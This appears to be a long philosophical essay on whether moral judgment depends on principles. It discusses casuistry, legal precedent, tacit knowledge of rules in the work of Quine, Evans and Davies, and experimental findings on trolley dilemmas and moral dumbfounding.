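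### Beauchamp's reply to the casuists

Beauchamp thinks that casuists use principles whether they admit it or not. Suppose that M will die without bone marrow from S. However many facts we add, he says, we can't conclude that S ought to donate unless we also accept something like "everyone ought to help others survive by donating bone marrow". Similarly, he argues, nobody can get from one case to the next without a "norm of moral relevance" that connects them, and this norm is not one of the facts of either case.

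Beauchamp's example doesn't help him much. Most people would say that a mother ought to donate if she could save her child at little risk to herself, but far fewer believe that everyone ought to donate to anyone who needs it. People who don't accept the general principle can't have derived their verdict about the mother from it. Beauchamp could offer a narrower principle, perhaps about parents, but he would have to think about cases to find it.

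He wouldn't object, since he holds that principles start out abstract and that people have to "specify" them as problems arise. For example, a doctor who does research on her own patients owes those patients the best care and owes future patients new knowledge. A committee might rule that nobody may be both doctor and researcher to the same patients, or that a doctor may do so if she tells her patients about the conflict. He describes such rules as partly invented, and he accepts that principles don't settle every conflict between principles. Jonsen says that casuists use maxims and have to decide which one should govern the case, so in practice the two sides would deliberate in much the same way.

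Casuists and Beauchamp still disagree about what principles are. Many casuists think principles only summarise what people have learned from cases, a view particularists can accept. Beauchamp needs his norms of relevance to be more than summaries, and to be in place before anyone compares cases.

### An inn, a railway berth and a steamboat

Lawyers have the same dispute, and it is easier to follow in law because judges publish their reasons. Under the old common law, innkeepers had to repay guests for anything stolen from their rooms, even if the innkeepers had been careful. New York's courts made a railway pay for a theft from a passenger in a sleeping berth only if it had been careless. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company* (1896), a passenger on a night boat to Albany locked his cabin and went to sleep, and a thief, apparently reaching through the window, took $160 from his clothes.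 The court made the company pay without proof of carelessness. It called the boat "a floating inn" and said that a passenger in an open railway berth could not expect the security of a locked cabin.

Suppose a railway introduces private compartments with locks, and somebody robs one. What the steamboat decision requires here depends on what we think a precedent does.

The precedent may lay down a rule, such as "a carrier that rents out private rooms for the night must make good any theft from them". Under that rule, the railway has to pay. But the opinion fits other rules equally well, including one that applies only to boats. Later courts also distinguish precedents, declining to follow them because the new case is different in some way. If each court can add an exception whenever it finds a difference, it is hard to see how the rule binds anyone. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who think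 precedents bind only as rules, therefore accept that a court which distinguishes a precedent in this way is overruling part of it.

Grant Lamond rejects the idea that precedents are rules in "Do Precedents Create Rules?" (2005). In his view, the steamboat decision settles that, on those facts, the reasons for making the company pay defeated the reasons against. Later courts have to treat this as correct, but they may decide differently if a difference in the facts justifies it. John Horty made a similar idea precise in "Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent" (2011). Let r be the reason on which the court relied, and let L be the set of all the considerations on the losing side. If Z is a set of considerations that favour the side that won, and W a set that favour the side that lost, the decision ranks Z above W whenever

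$$W \subseteq L \quad\text{and}\quad r \subseteq Z$$

So the winning reason still outweighs everything it outweighed before, and this holds if the winning side gets stronger or the losing side gets weaker. Suppose that r is "the passenger had a locked private room" and that the only thing in L is "the company's main business is transport". The passenger in the railway compartment has the same reason in his favor, and the railway has no new reason in its favor, so he must win. But if the railway had offered him a free safe and he had ignored it, W would contain something that is not in L. The precedent doesn't rank that combination, so the court may go either way. Its decision then adds a new ranking, which must not contradict the earlier ones.

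Horty also proved that courts bound in this way have exactly as much freedom as courts that treat precedents as rules but may narrow them to fit each new case. The choice between rules and weights therefore matters less than it seems. A particularist will still object that Horty decides beforehand which side each consideration favours, so that a locked door always favours the passenger. A holist would expect exceptions, and might say that the lock favours the company if the passenger had locked out the steward whose job was to guard his luggage.

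Finally, the steamboat case may be only a point of comparison for the train case. Toulmin says that when judges have to balance competing claims, precedents may guide them, but only by clarifying broad maxims. American labour arbitrators read earlier awards without being bound by them, and in Switzerland nobody publishes the awards. This use of precedent is close to Dancy's view of past cases as reminders. It fits arbitration well but ordinary courts badly, because a trial judge who thinks the steamboat decision was a mistake usually has to follow it anyway.

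This last point limits what we can learn about morality from the law. Courts stick to doubtful precedents so that people know what to expect and judges don't undo one another's work, but nobody has to repeat a moral verdict once they see that it was wrong. Even if every legal precedent laid down a rule, the rule might be binding because of the court's authority, and it need not explain why anything is right.

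### Whether a likeness needs a rule behind it

A steamboat is like an inn because both have rooms with locks, and like a train because both burn coal, sell tickets and move. Several legal theorists think that deciding which similarities count takes a rule.

In "Exemplary Reasoning" (1996), Scott Brewer divides reasoning by analogy into stages. The judge first looks at the cases and thinks of a rule that would explain why a similarity matters, perhaps that whoever invites travellers to sleep behind a locked door must protect their belongings. She tests the rule against other decisions and asks what could justify it. Then she applies it to the new case by deduction. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008), Alexander and Sherwin deny that there is any special kind of reasoning by analogy. They think a judge who finds two cases alike is either deducing her answer from a rule or reporting an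 intuition.

Lloyd Weinreb, who discusses the steamboat case in *Legal Reason* (2005), replies that people recognise important likenesses all the time from their experience of how things work. A cook who has burnt milk in a thin pan will be careful with custard in the same pan, without needing a rule about dairy products. Judges similarly know a lot about travel and the law. For Weinreb, the rule that Brewer describes mostly restates the judge's conclusion after she has reached it. Applying the rule would also take the same ability, since a judge would have to see whether a berth with a thick curtain and a latch is enough like a locked room.

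Weinreb seems right about how judges reach their conclusions, though Brewer has a better case if his claim is about how they defend them. The steamboat company's lawyers were entitled to ask why the lock mattered more than the water, and the court could answer that passengers behind a locked door expect to be safe. Like the basis of a moral verdict, that reason carries over to other locked doors unless they differ in some relevant way. But it leaves open which differences are relevant, and Brewer's rule would have to specify them before a judge could deduce anything from it.

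### How verdicts turn into rules

Toulmin's best example of judging without stated principles is early Rome. Relying on the legal historian Peter Stein, he says that for about three hundred years the priests who judged disputes there cited no general rules and didn't have to give reasons. Rules came later, as the number of cases grew and junior judges, whom people trusted less, had to hear some of them. Law schools also needed something to teach, the empire had to reconcile its subjects' customs with Roman law, its officials needed instructions, and educated lawyers were reading Greek philosophy.

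So a community can settle its disputes for centuries without stating principles. But the priests may have been following unstated rules, since Toulmin stresses that early Rome was small and its people shared a tradition about what was fair. Explicit rules were introduced mostly for reasons of trust, teaching and uniformity. These reasons explain why such rules are useful in a large society, but they have no bearing on whether any standards make acts right or wrong.

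Kellogg, in *Moral Dilemmas, Ethical Particularism, and Dewey’s Continuum of Normative Inquiry*, thinks particularism and generalism describe different stages of this process. He imagines one of the first roundabouts, before anyone has settled who gives way. Ms Quickly dashes in and a lorry hits her. Her barrister can bring up her clean driving record, her hurry to get to church and the scandalous books in the lorry, and the other side can turn the same facts against her. As accidents pile up, cautious drivers start waiting before they enter, and courts stop considering facts like her hurry to get to church. Eventually the authorities make waiting the rule, and under that rule she was simply in the wrong.

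The account is plausible for roundabouts, where people mainly need everyone to follow the same rule, and more than one rule can work. For much of the twentieth century, drivers on French roundabouts had to give way to those entering. It is much less plausible that leaving the Tuskegee men untreated became wrong because people had settled on a practice.

### Agreement and error

A group can reason carefully from case to case and still reach terrible conclusions. Beauchamp warns that a mistake in an early case may be repeated in later ones, and that casuists have no clear method for catching it. He says casuistry declined in the seventeenth century because rival casuists could "justify" opposite conclusions. Jonsen himself calls it perilous to allow exceptions to principles, because unscrupulous people will look for ones that suit them. Gaffney adds that casuists have often been insensitive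 to large-scale moral questions, which are less obvious than the case in front of them.

Beauchamp's remedy is a stable framework of principles, but he takes them from the morality that reasonable people already share, which can also be mistaken. His article quotes Thomas Percival, the English physician who wrote the first developed account of medical ethics in 1803. Percival considered a patient who might die if he learned the truth about his illness. Appealing to "the common principles of humanity", he concluded that the patient had lost his right to hear the truth, and that a doctor who answered him honestly would do him a gross wrong.

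## When someone can be said to know a principle tacitly

Percival could state the principles he relied on. The early Roman priests cited none, and the American commissioners agreed about research on five-year-olds but not about why. Generalists often say that people like the priests and commissioners grasp a principle tacitly, meaning that it shapes their verdicts even though they can't put it into words. This may be true, but anyone could say the same about any judge whose verdicts show some order. It isn't obvious how having a tacit principle differs from merely judging as if one had it.

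### Fitting a rule and following it

The best-known form of the problem comes from W. V. Quine. His *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English. One uses an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other uses a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up sounding alike. For Quine, a rule fits your behaviour if it describes it truly, and it guides you only if you know the rule and can state it. Both grammars therefore fit what every boy says, but each guides only the half who were taught it. Native English speakers fit both grammars as a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies.

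Similarly, Horty's proof about precedent implies that even with a complete list of a court's decisions, we couldn't tell whether the court treated precedents as rules or as rankings of reasons.

When people's moral judgments match a principle, this shows only that the principle fits their judgments, not that it guides them. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that ordinary people's moral judgments often track the principles that philosophers and lawyers state. They say that for a long time psychologists assumed a simple explanation for this match, that people consciously reason with explicit principles they can put into words.

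The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed a way of following rules that lies between what Quine called fitting and guiding. He thought English speakers follow rules they can't state, so one grammar may be the one they have in mind and another may be wrong, even if both allow the same sentences. Quine didn't rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one grammar over the other, since it would have to go beyond which sentences speakers accept. He thought asking the speakers wouldn't help either, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves.

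John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that moral philosophers could learn from Chomsky. People recognise new sentences as grammatical, and linguists explain this with principles much more complicated than any that speakers can state. Rawls thought a good account of our sense of justice might similarly need principles that go well beyond those people cite in everyday life. Hauser, Young and Cushman turned the suggestion into a research programme in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008). They propose that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces verdicts from the causes and consequences of actions. Their reply to critics, *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy* (2011), says that this faculty applies general principles to particular examples, and that the principles are "unconsciously operative and inaccessible".

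The comparison with grammar makes tacit principles seem less mysterious, but it also raises Quine's question of which set of moral principles, if any, guides a person's judgments when several sets fit the same verdicts. Something besides the verdicts has to determine the answer.

### A language with a hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans suggested in 1981 what that might be. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains his example, a language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

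Ten names and ten predicates combine to form 100 sentences. We could state what these sentences mean with a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence, or with a structured theory of only 21: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for how to combine them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, and both fit a speaker who has never heard of either.

Evans looked at what causes her to understand the sentences. On his account, tacitly knowing the structured theory means having a separate disposition for each word. Wright explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (1986) that the right theory, on this view, has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up her dispositions. We can test whether she has a disposition for each word. If she does, and she learns a new name from one sentence, she should understand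 the other nine sentences with that name without further teaching. If she forgets what "a" means, she should no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John. A speaker who had stored the sentences separately could forget "John is bald" and still understand "John is happy".

Martin Davies (1987) found a counterexample to the test as it stood. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all hundred sentences separately, in memory cells arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. The cells need nutrients, and when part of the supply fails, a whole row or column goes blank. She can therefore lose all the sentences about John together, as if she had forgotten the name "John", although she never had a separate piece of knowledge about it.

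Davies's remedy was to ask how she revises what she knows. Suppose she becomes convinced that "a" in "Fa" refers to Harry. If one state underlies her understanding of all ten sentences with "a", she should reinterpret the other nine too. If the cells merely share a supply of nutrients, correcting one should leave the others unchanged, because the supply is unrelated to what the cells contain.

### Two judges who always agree

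We can build a moral version of the example. Take ten kinds of act, such as lying, breaking a promise and taking someone's bicycle, and ten circumstances, such as doing it for a laugh, to spare someone's feelings or to save a life. This makes a hundred cases. Nora has learned the hundred verdicts one by one. Felix has a setting gᵢ for how grave each kind of act is, and a setting eⱼ for how much each circumstance can justify. He judges an act to be wrong whenever

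$$g_i > e_j$$

Nora and Felix give the same verdict in every case, and they differ only when something changes. Neither can say how they reach their verdicts, and Felix doesn't know he has any settings.

| What happens | Nora | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| They meet an eleventh kind of act | She has to learn ten new verdicts | He needs four at most, if somebody chooses the cases well |
| They forget something | She can lose any one verdict and keep the rest | Losing one setting leaves him unsure about ten cases |
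| They change their mind about lying to spare someone's feelings | She changes one verdict | He may change several |

Felix needs only four verdicts because he already knows how the circumstances compare. If no two of them justify equally much, he can rank them by how much they justify, and the new act will be wrong in every circumstance below a certain point. That leaves eleven possible patterns, from wrong in none of the circumstances to wrong in all ten, and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to sixteen. For the last row, suppose the acts have gravities from 1 to 10, and Felix has treated sparing someone's feelings as able to justify anything up to 5. If he comes to think that it justifies nothing above 2, his verdicts on the acts with gravities 3, 4 and 5 change from permissible to wrong, and the other 97 stay the same.

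Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that if the machine that best simulates a person's behaviour works by following a set of instructions, then the person tacitly knows those instructions, because similar effects have similar causes. Nora is a problem for this argument because a machine with Felix's twenty settings would reproduce all her verdicts, but she has no such settings. Fodor could reply that the best simulation must also match how she learns and forgets, but his argument would then depend on the same kind of evidence as Evans's.

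Evidence against Nora's way of judging doesn't by itself support Felix's. Hardly anybody thinks that people store a separate verdict for every case, and particularists certainly don't. They would expect a good judge to be more like Iris, who remembers some cases and treats a new one like those it most resembles. Like Felix, Iris would learn quickly and often revise several verdicts together, but her revisions should spread by overall resemblance. If she changed her mind about a lie told to a nervous bride, she might next reconsider a broken promise to a nervous bride, and reconsider a lie told to a bank manager much later or not at all. If Felix changed his mind about lying, his verdict on the lie to the bank manager should change immediately.

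So an experimenter could in principle tell Iris from Felix, but the difference won't always be clear. If Iris compares cases almost entirely by the kind of act and the circumstance, her revisions will look much like Felix's.

Someone could also pass the test for some principles but not others. A judge like Ross, who found no general rule for weighing duties, might have something like Felix's settings for kinds of act but lack the rule that turns them into verdicts. If somebody convinced her that promises matter more than she had thought, she would take all broken promises more seriously, but we couldn't tell from this which of her verdicts would change.

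Even Felix may not have moral principles. Crispin Wright objected that Evans's test might reveal only a sensitivity to the syntax of sentences, not their meaning. Felix's settings raise a similar doubt, because each gravity may record how angry adults became when he did that kind of thing as a child. His verdicts would then have the right causal structure, but the settings would be about anger. Alexander Miller replied to Wright that a theory which has to deliver the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. A generalist could similarly argue that states which reliably deliver moral verdicts have moral content. But if adults got angry only when they should, a boy could learn to predict their anger perfectly without knowing what is wrong with taking a bicycle.

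### Whether the person can use what she knows

Evans denied that tacit knowledge of grammar is like ordinary belief. He thought that a belief has to be available for many different projects, whereas tacit knowledge of grammar only helps people speak and understand a language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates this with a woman called Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse to eat it, warn her friends or serve it to her enemies. She may even eat a spoonful every day, if she wants to become immune to cyanide and thinks that small doses will help, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the soup can only avoid it.

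Stephen Stich made a related point in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978). Suppose the part of your mind that processes English contains a rule, and you believe that if English has this rule, then Chomsky is badly mistaken. You won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule isn't available to your reasoning. If you believed that English had the rule, you probably would draw that conclusion.

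Suppose Felix consistently treats promises to the dead as less important than promises to the living, and a lawyer convinces him that if promises to the dead count for less, the law gives wills too much force. If he believes they do count for less, he is likely to conclude that the law should change. If the information is confined to the settings that produce his verdicts about promises, he may go on defending the law until somebody points out the pattern in those verdicts.

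Ordinary moral views generally seem more like Susie's belief than like grammar. People who think promises matter avoid making ones they can't keep, teach their children to keep theirs, and expect trouble when they break one. But Iris could do all of this without any general belief about promises. She can foresee that breaking her promise tomorrow would be wrong by comparing it with cases she remembers. To show that she has a general belief, we need something like the lawyer's argument, which only a general claim about promises would complete.

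If a principle fails this test, it may still explain a person's verdicts, but it is doubtful that she knows it. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that what Evans and Davies describe "isn't any form of knowledge", because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or with concepts that she grasps. This is a problem for generalists who want tacit principles to help justify a verdict. An internal state that a judge can't reason with may cause her to give the right verdict, but it is hard to see how it could be part of her reason for giving it.

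### Recognising a principle and correcting oneself by it

Thomas Nagel proposed a less demanding criterion in 1969, drawn from psychoanalysis. A patient may deny that he resents his brother and later come to see that he does. For Nagel, the patient must recognise this "from the inside" rather than merely infer it from his own behaviour. Nagel thought that people often have the same experience when somebody accurately states a rule of grammar they have followed for years. He saw good reason to speak of knowledge where such recognition is possible, even if nobody ever states the rule.

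In 1971 Stich replied that most rules of grammar are too abstract and technical for ordinary speakers to recognise. Moral principles are easier to recognise. Almost everyone who hears that breaking a promise counts against an act will agree at once, and many will feel that they knew it all along.

People can have this feeling of recognition about principles that conflict. Suppose two students both think that the woman at the roadside was right to break her promise. One might feel that Ross's duties are what she had believed all along, while the other might feel the same about Moore's theory that we should produce as much good as possible. Each may be right about herself, or may have found a plausible principle that she hadn't held before, and we can't tell which from her feeling of recognition.

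Recognition also doesn't show that the student used the principle to judge the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a cyclist who can explain how her bicycle works when interviewed in the garage. It doesn't follow that she uses this knowledge during the race.

A further criterion is whether people correct themselves by the principle. People who hold a principle can break it and know that they have, whereas a stone that didn't fall as the law of falling bodies predicts wouldn't have made a mistake. King David, for example, could condemn himself by a principle against taking what little the weak have, even if he had ignored it when he took Uriah's wife. Evans thought that tacit rules of grammar are different, because we can't explain a departure from one by saying that the speaker still knew the rule but didn't think of it at the time.

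Suppose Felix excuses his sister for reading a private letter, although last month he condemned a colleague for doing the same. When he notices, he will probably feel that he must change one of the verdicts or find a difference between the cases. Particularists can explain this as a demand for consistency, without a principle. It would be stronger evidence that he was guided by a principle if he accepted one and gave up a conflicting verdict that still seemed right to him. If he always rewrites the principle instead, it is just a record of his verdicts.

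### Principles that nothing in the mind represents

The philosopher Ron Mallon raised a more basic difficulty for the grammar analogy. According to Hauser and colleagues, he distinguishes a theory that correctly describes the pattern in people's verdicts from a theory that people actually have in their heads. A mental process could produce exactly the verdicts that a principle requires without representing that principle. Mallon is happy for psychologists to use the analogy in studying moral judgment, but he argues in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that there is no evidence for a specialised moral faculty.

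Hauser and colleagues used mostly trolley-style dilemmas to study several principles, one of which is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. People's verdicts might fit this principle for a reason unrelated to morality. Perhaps people see anything used as a means as more intentional than a side effect, whether or not it is harmful, and then condemn intentional harms more strongly. They would judge as the principle requires, but their minds would contain no principle about means and side effects.

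Hauser and colleagues accept Mallon's distinction and say they are looking for principles in the head. But when they ask whether the principles that describe people's verdicts also make up people's moral knowledge, they answer, "At present we cannot say." They allow that a principle might have its effect earlier, while people work out what somebody caused or intended and before they make a moral judgment. They think further research can settle this.

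A mind must be able to follow some principles without representing them, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. Suppose the tortoise accepts that torturing cats for fun is wrong and that some teenagers are torturing a cat for fun, but asks why he should conclude that they are doing wrong. Achilles says that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this as a third premise, then asks why he should accept the conclusion given all three. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, so at some point the tortoise has to draw the conclusion without adding another.

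Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about action. People can consult a rule sensibly or stupidly, since they have to pick one that suits the situation and apply it with judgment. If doing anything sensibly required consulting a rule first, they would need another rule for consulting that one, and so on, and nobody could begin.

These regresses are a serious problem for anyone who thinks a judge must consult a principle before each verdict, but not for Felix, who doesn't consult one. They also don't support particularism, since they would apply equally to logic.

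In "Morphological Rationalism and the Psychology of Moral Judgment" (2007), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a position between the two sides. They think a mind's standing structure can contain information, which they call morphological content. This information affects how the mind gets from one thought to the next, but the mind doesn't have to represent it along the way. On their view, people can possess moral principles in this way. Someone who gives a reason only after reaching her verdict may therefore be giving the reason that actually moved her, even if she didn't think of it at the time.

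A coin sorter can help explain tacit knowledge. In some sorters, each coin rolls down a sloping track until it reaches a hole big enough to fall through. The sorter separates coins by size because of how big the holes are, but nothing inside it represents a rule about sizes. Enlarging one hole changes how the sorter treats every coin of a certain size.

Causal structure also can't be enough for knowledge, since the coin sorter has that structure and knows nothing. Horgan and Timmons can answer that people, unlike coin sorters, also have moral concepts and respond to reasons. But a particularist may accept everything they say about the structure of the mind and call that structure a trained sensitivity. McDowell's virtuous person presumably also has something in her brain that explains what she notices. This is just a dispute about words unless there is a fact about whether the structure embodies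 a principle about promises, as in Felix, or only a tendency to treat similar cases alike, as in Iris.

### Whether anyone could find out

Critics can say that tacit principles make generalism impossible to test. Suppose Felix unexpectedly excuses a man who took a bicycle as a joke. A generalist can say that Felix's principle was more complicated than we thought, or that Felix was tired and misapplied it. Linguists similarly distinguish what speakers know from how well they perform on a given day, and the distinction is often reasonable. But if a generalist can always give one of these explanations, no verdict of Felix's would count against the claim that he has principles.

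This is Quine's complaint again. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King argues that Chomsky never adequately answered it, although most people think he did. But King thinks an approach suggested by Michael Devitt can take Quine's criticisms seriously without being devastating to generative grammar.

The charge is fair against generalists who cite only verdicts, but less fair against those who also say how the verdicts should change together. Suppose Felix has a tacit principle about promises, and somebody persuades him that one broken promise was worse than he thought because promises matter more than he had realised. His view of other broken promises should then change too. If it never did, that would count against his having the principle, whatever his original verdicts were. One such failure wouldn't be decisive, since he might see a relevant difference between the cases, but a generalist who explained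 away every failure this way would make the claim untestable.

Particularists need to make predictions as well. If they attribute every pattern of learning and revision to a trained sensitivity, their account is no easier to test than their opponents'. For Iris, they can at least make the definite prediction that changes of mind will follow resemblance between whole cases more closely than they follow any single feature.

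### What each side has to show

Generalists who claim only that principles make acts right or wrong don't need tacit knowledge. Those who use principles to explain why people judge new cases reliably need the kind of evidence that Evans and Davies proposed, showing that people's verdicts depend on separate states for morally important features. Those states must track what actually makes acts wrong, rather than something like adults' anger, but people don't have to represent the principles or recognise them. McKeever and Ridge have a harder task. They say that a practically wise person can put into words all the considerations that might matter, so Wanda would have to recognise her principles and probably state them too.

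Generalists who say that knowing a verdict requires knowing a general moral truth have to meet Stich's criterion as well. If the principle is part of what a judge knows, and helps justify her verdict about the teenagers and the cat, she should be able to reason with it. Evidence that she has settings like Felix's wouldn't be enough to show that she knows the principle.

When particularists deny that judges deduce their verdicts from principles, they don't rule out judges like Felix, who deduces nothing. To show that moral competence doesn't depend on principles, even unstated ones, they need a judge more like Iris who is as reliable as Felix and gives her verdicts for the right reasons. One such judge would refute the claim that competence requires principles, even if everyone else judged as Felix does.

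## Experiments on the principles people follow, state and learn

Felix, whose verdicts came from settings he didn't know he had, and Iris, who compared new cases with remembered ones, are invented. Psychologists can't watch real people form verdicts, but they can change one feature of a story and see whether people's verdicts change. They can also ask people to explain their verdicts, or show them a few violations of a rule and see how far they extend it.

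### Stopping a runaway train

Many of the stories are about runaway trains. John Mikhail, who developed Rawls's comparison between morality and grammar, was testing people on them in the 1990s. He also co-wrote *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which reported the answers of about 5,000 visitors to a website.

In one story, Denise is a passenger on an out-of-control train that is about to hit five people. She can turn it onto a side track, where it will hit one person instead. When asked whether she may do this, 89 per cent of people said yes. In another story, Frank can save the five only by shoving a heavy man off a footbridge into the train's path, and only 11 per cent said that he may.

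Frank uses the man's body to stop the train, whereas the death on Denise's side track is a side effect. But Frank also touches his victim, and he creates a new danger, while Denise redirects an existing one. To isolate the difference between means and side effects, the researchers wrote two more stories, in which Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train round a loop. In Ned's story, a heavy man on the loop will stop the train. In Oscar's, a heavy object will stop it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Of the people asked, 56 per cent accepted what Ned did and 72 per cent accepted what Oscar did.

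The gap between judgments of Denise and Frank was about the same whether or not people had studied moral philosophy, and it hardly varied with sex, age or education. This doesn't show that the pattern is universal, since everyone answered in English and more than four-fifths of those who judged Denise and Frank were American.

The gap between Ned and Oscar is much smaller, and it almost vanished when the same people judged both stories in one session, with only 5.8 per cent giving different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the stories looked so alike that people repeated their answers. They wrote to some people who had seen only one of the stories, and about twenty weeks later showed them the other. Of the 207 who replied, a third accepted what Oscar did and rejected what Ned did. But the researchers had written only to people whose first answer fitted the distinction. So the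 distinction probably affects some people's verdicts but not most people's.

### Asking people to explain themselves

The researchers also asked people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's to say why. They marked the answers generously, counting any factual difference between the stories as an adequate explanation, but only 30 per cent of the 330 answers they marked were adequate. Some people said that Denise was right because five lives matter more than one and that Frank was wrong because killing is wrong, without explaining why the numbers mattered in only one of the stories. Three of the 23 answers they marked about Ned and Oscar were adequate.

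These figures leave out another 267 answers about Denise and Frank, which the researchers set aside because they were blank or added something to the story, for example that a man's body couldn't stop a train. If we count all of these as failures, only about one person in six explained the difference. But if some people really thought that the man's body couldn't stop a train, they had a good reason to reject what Frank did.

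Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared three patterns in the same way. They gave 332 people thirty test stories and asked them to rate each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed eighteen pairs, and the two stories in each pair differed in one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, which saves five people. This story is paired with each of three others. Jeff gets the same result by not pulling a lever that would have kept the man from falling. Another Frank pushes the man with his hands. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it.

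In seventeen of the eighteen pairs, people's ratings differed reliably in the direction the researchers expected. They rated harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions, harm used as a means as worse than harm caused as a side effect, and harm by physical contact as worse than harm without it. Most of the differences were less than one point on the scale. The researchers then asked people to justify the differences in their own ratings and analysed 526 answers.

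| What made the harm seem worse | Adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting, compared with letting it happen | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm as a means, compared with a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Physical contact, compared with none | 60% | 4% | 13% |

So whether people can state the pattern in their verdicts depends on the pattern. This is a problem both for the view that people always reason consciously from principles they could state and for the view that they never do. Cushman and colleagues point out that the evidence against conscious reasoning is stronger than the evidence for it. Someone who can't state a pattern was presumably not reasoning from it consciously, but someone who can state it may have worked it out only when asked.

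They call all three patterns "principles", meaning only that a single factor consistently changes people's verdicts, whatever the mechanism. A moral principle also has to help explain why acts are right or wrong, and the pattern about physical contact probably doesn't. Many people who noticed it in their own ratings didn't want to defend it. One of them wrote that the view behind the ratings was "hard to justify now". So people can recognise that a factor shapes their verdicts without accepting it as a principle.

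The pattern about means and side effects may not come from a moral principle either. Hauser and his colleagues had allowed for this, and Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the pattern starts outside morality. The distinctions between acting and omitting and between means and side effects also affect how people think about nonmoral matters, and they seem to influence moral verdicts through that thinking. If so, a generalist no longer needs to suppose that ordinary people have a complicated tacit principle about means and side effects. They might apply a much simpler one, such as that it is worse to cause harm intentionally, to what they think Ned and Oscar intended.

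Researchers can show in this way that physical contact changes people's verdicts, but not whether it should. The people who rejected the pattern on reflection were also making a moral judgment, which could be mistaken. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the difference between means and side effects matters morally, and researchers can't settle that disagreement with the ratings.

### Julie and Mark

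The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people usually judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In 2000 he and two colleagues reported interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and then heard stories about incest and cannibalism. The experimenter also invited them to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls.

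In the incest story, which became famous, a brother and sister at college, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. The experimenter argued with every student who objected, and pointed out that nobody had come to harm. At the start, 20 per cent of the students said it was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the rest still thought it was wrong but couldn't give a reason that survived the argument. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

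In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. These students believed that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83 on average), but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

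Royzman and his co-authors then interviewed 28 other students in much the way Haidt had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. The students who disapproved gave about two reasons each before the counterargument and hardly any afterwards. Fifteen said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed there would be bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume that no harm would follow.

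Some of the reasons the students dropped were good regardless of what happened to Julie and Mark. Several students had said that the act could have caused harm. Royzman and colleagues compare the act to drunk driving, which we can condemn even when the driver gets home safely.

In their last study, they looked for people who really had no reason. Of 53 students, only 14 both believed that the act was harmless and accepted that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these had said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what most people think, which left one student out of 53 who was dumbfounded.

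This count may be too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that people often agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it's too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, Pat says "Yeah exactly!", though he had already decided. They also point out that an interviewer who confronts people with their inconsistencies pressures them to become consistent.

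McHugh and colleagues asked 110 people about Julie and Mark, and 20 were dumbfounded, meaning they chose the answer that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. When the researchers left out everybody who agreed with a principle about harm or norms, as Royzman had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they left out only the people who had both agreed with one of these principles and mentioned it when explaining their verdict in their own words, 52 remained and 8 were dumbfounded. The result therefore depends mostly on the rule for leaving people out. McHugh and colleagues have some evidence for their rule, since 12 of the 22 people who said that there was nothing wrong with the act had agreed with a principle that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn it.

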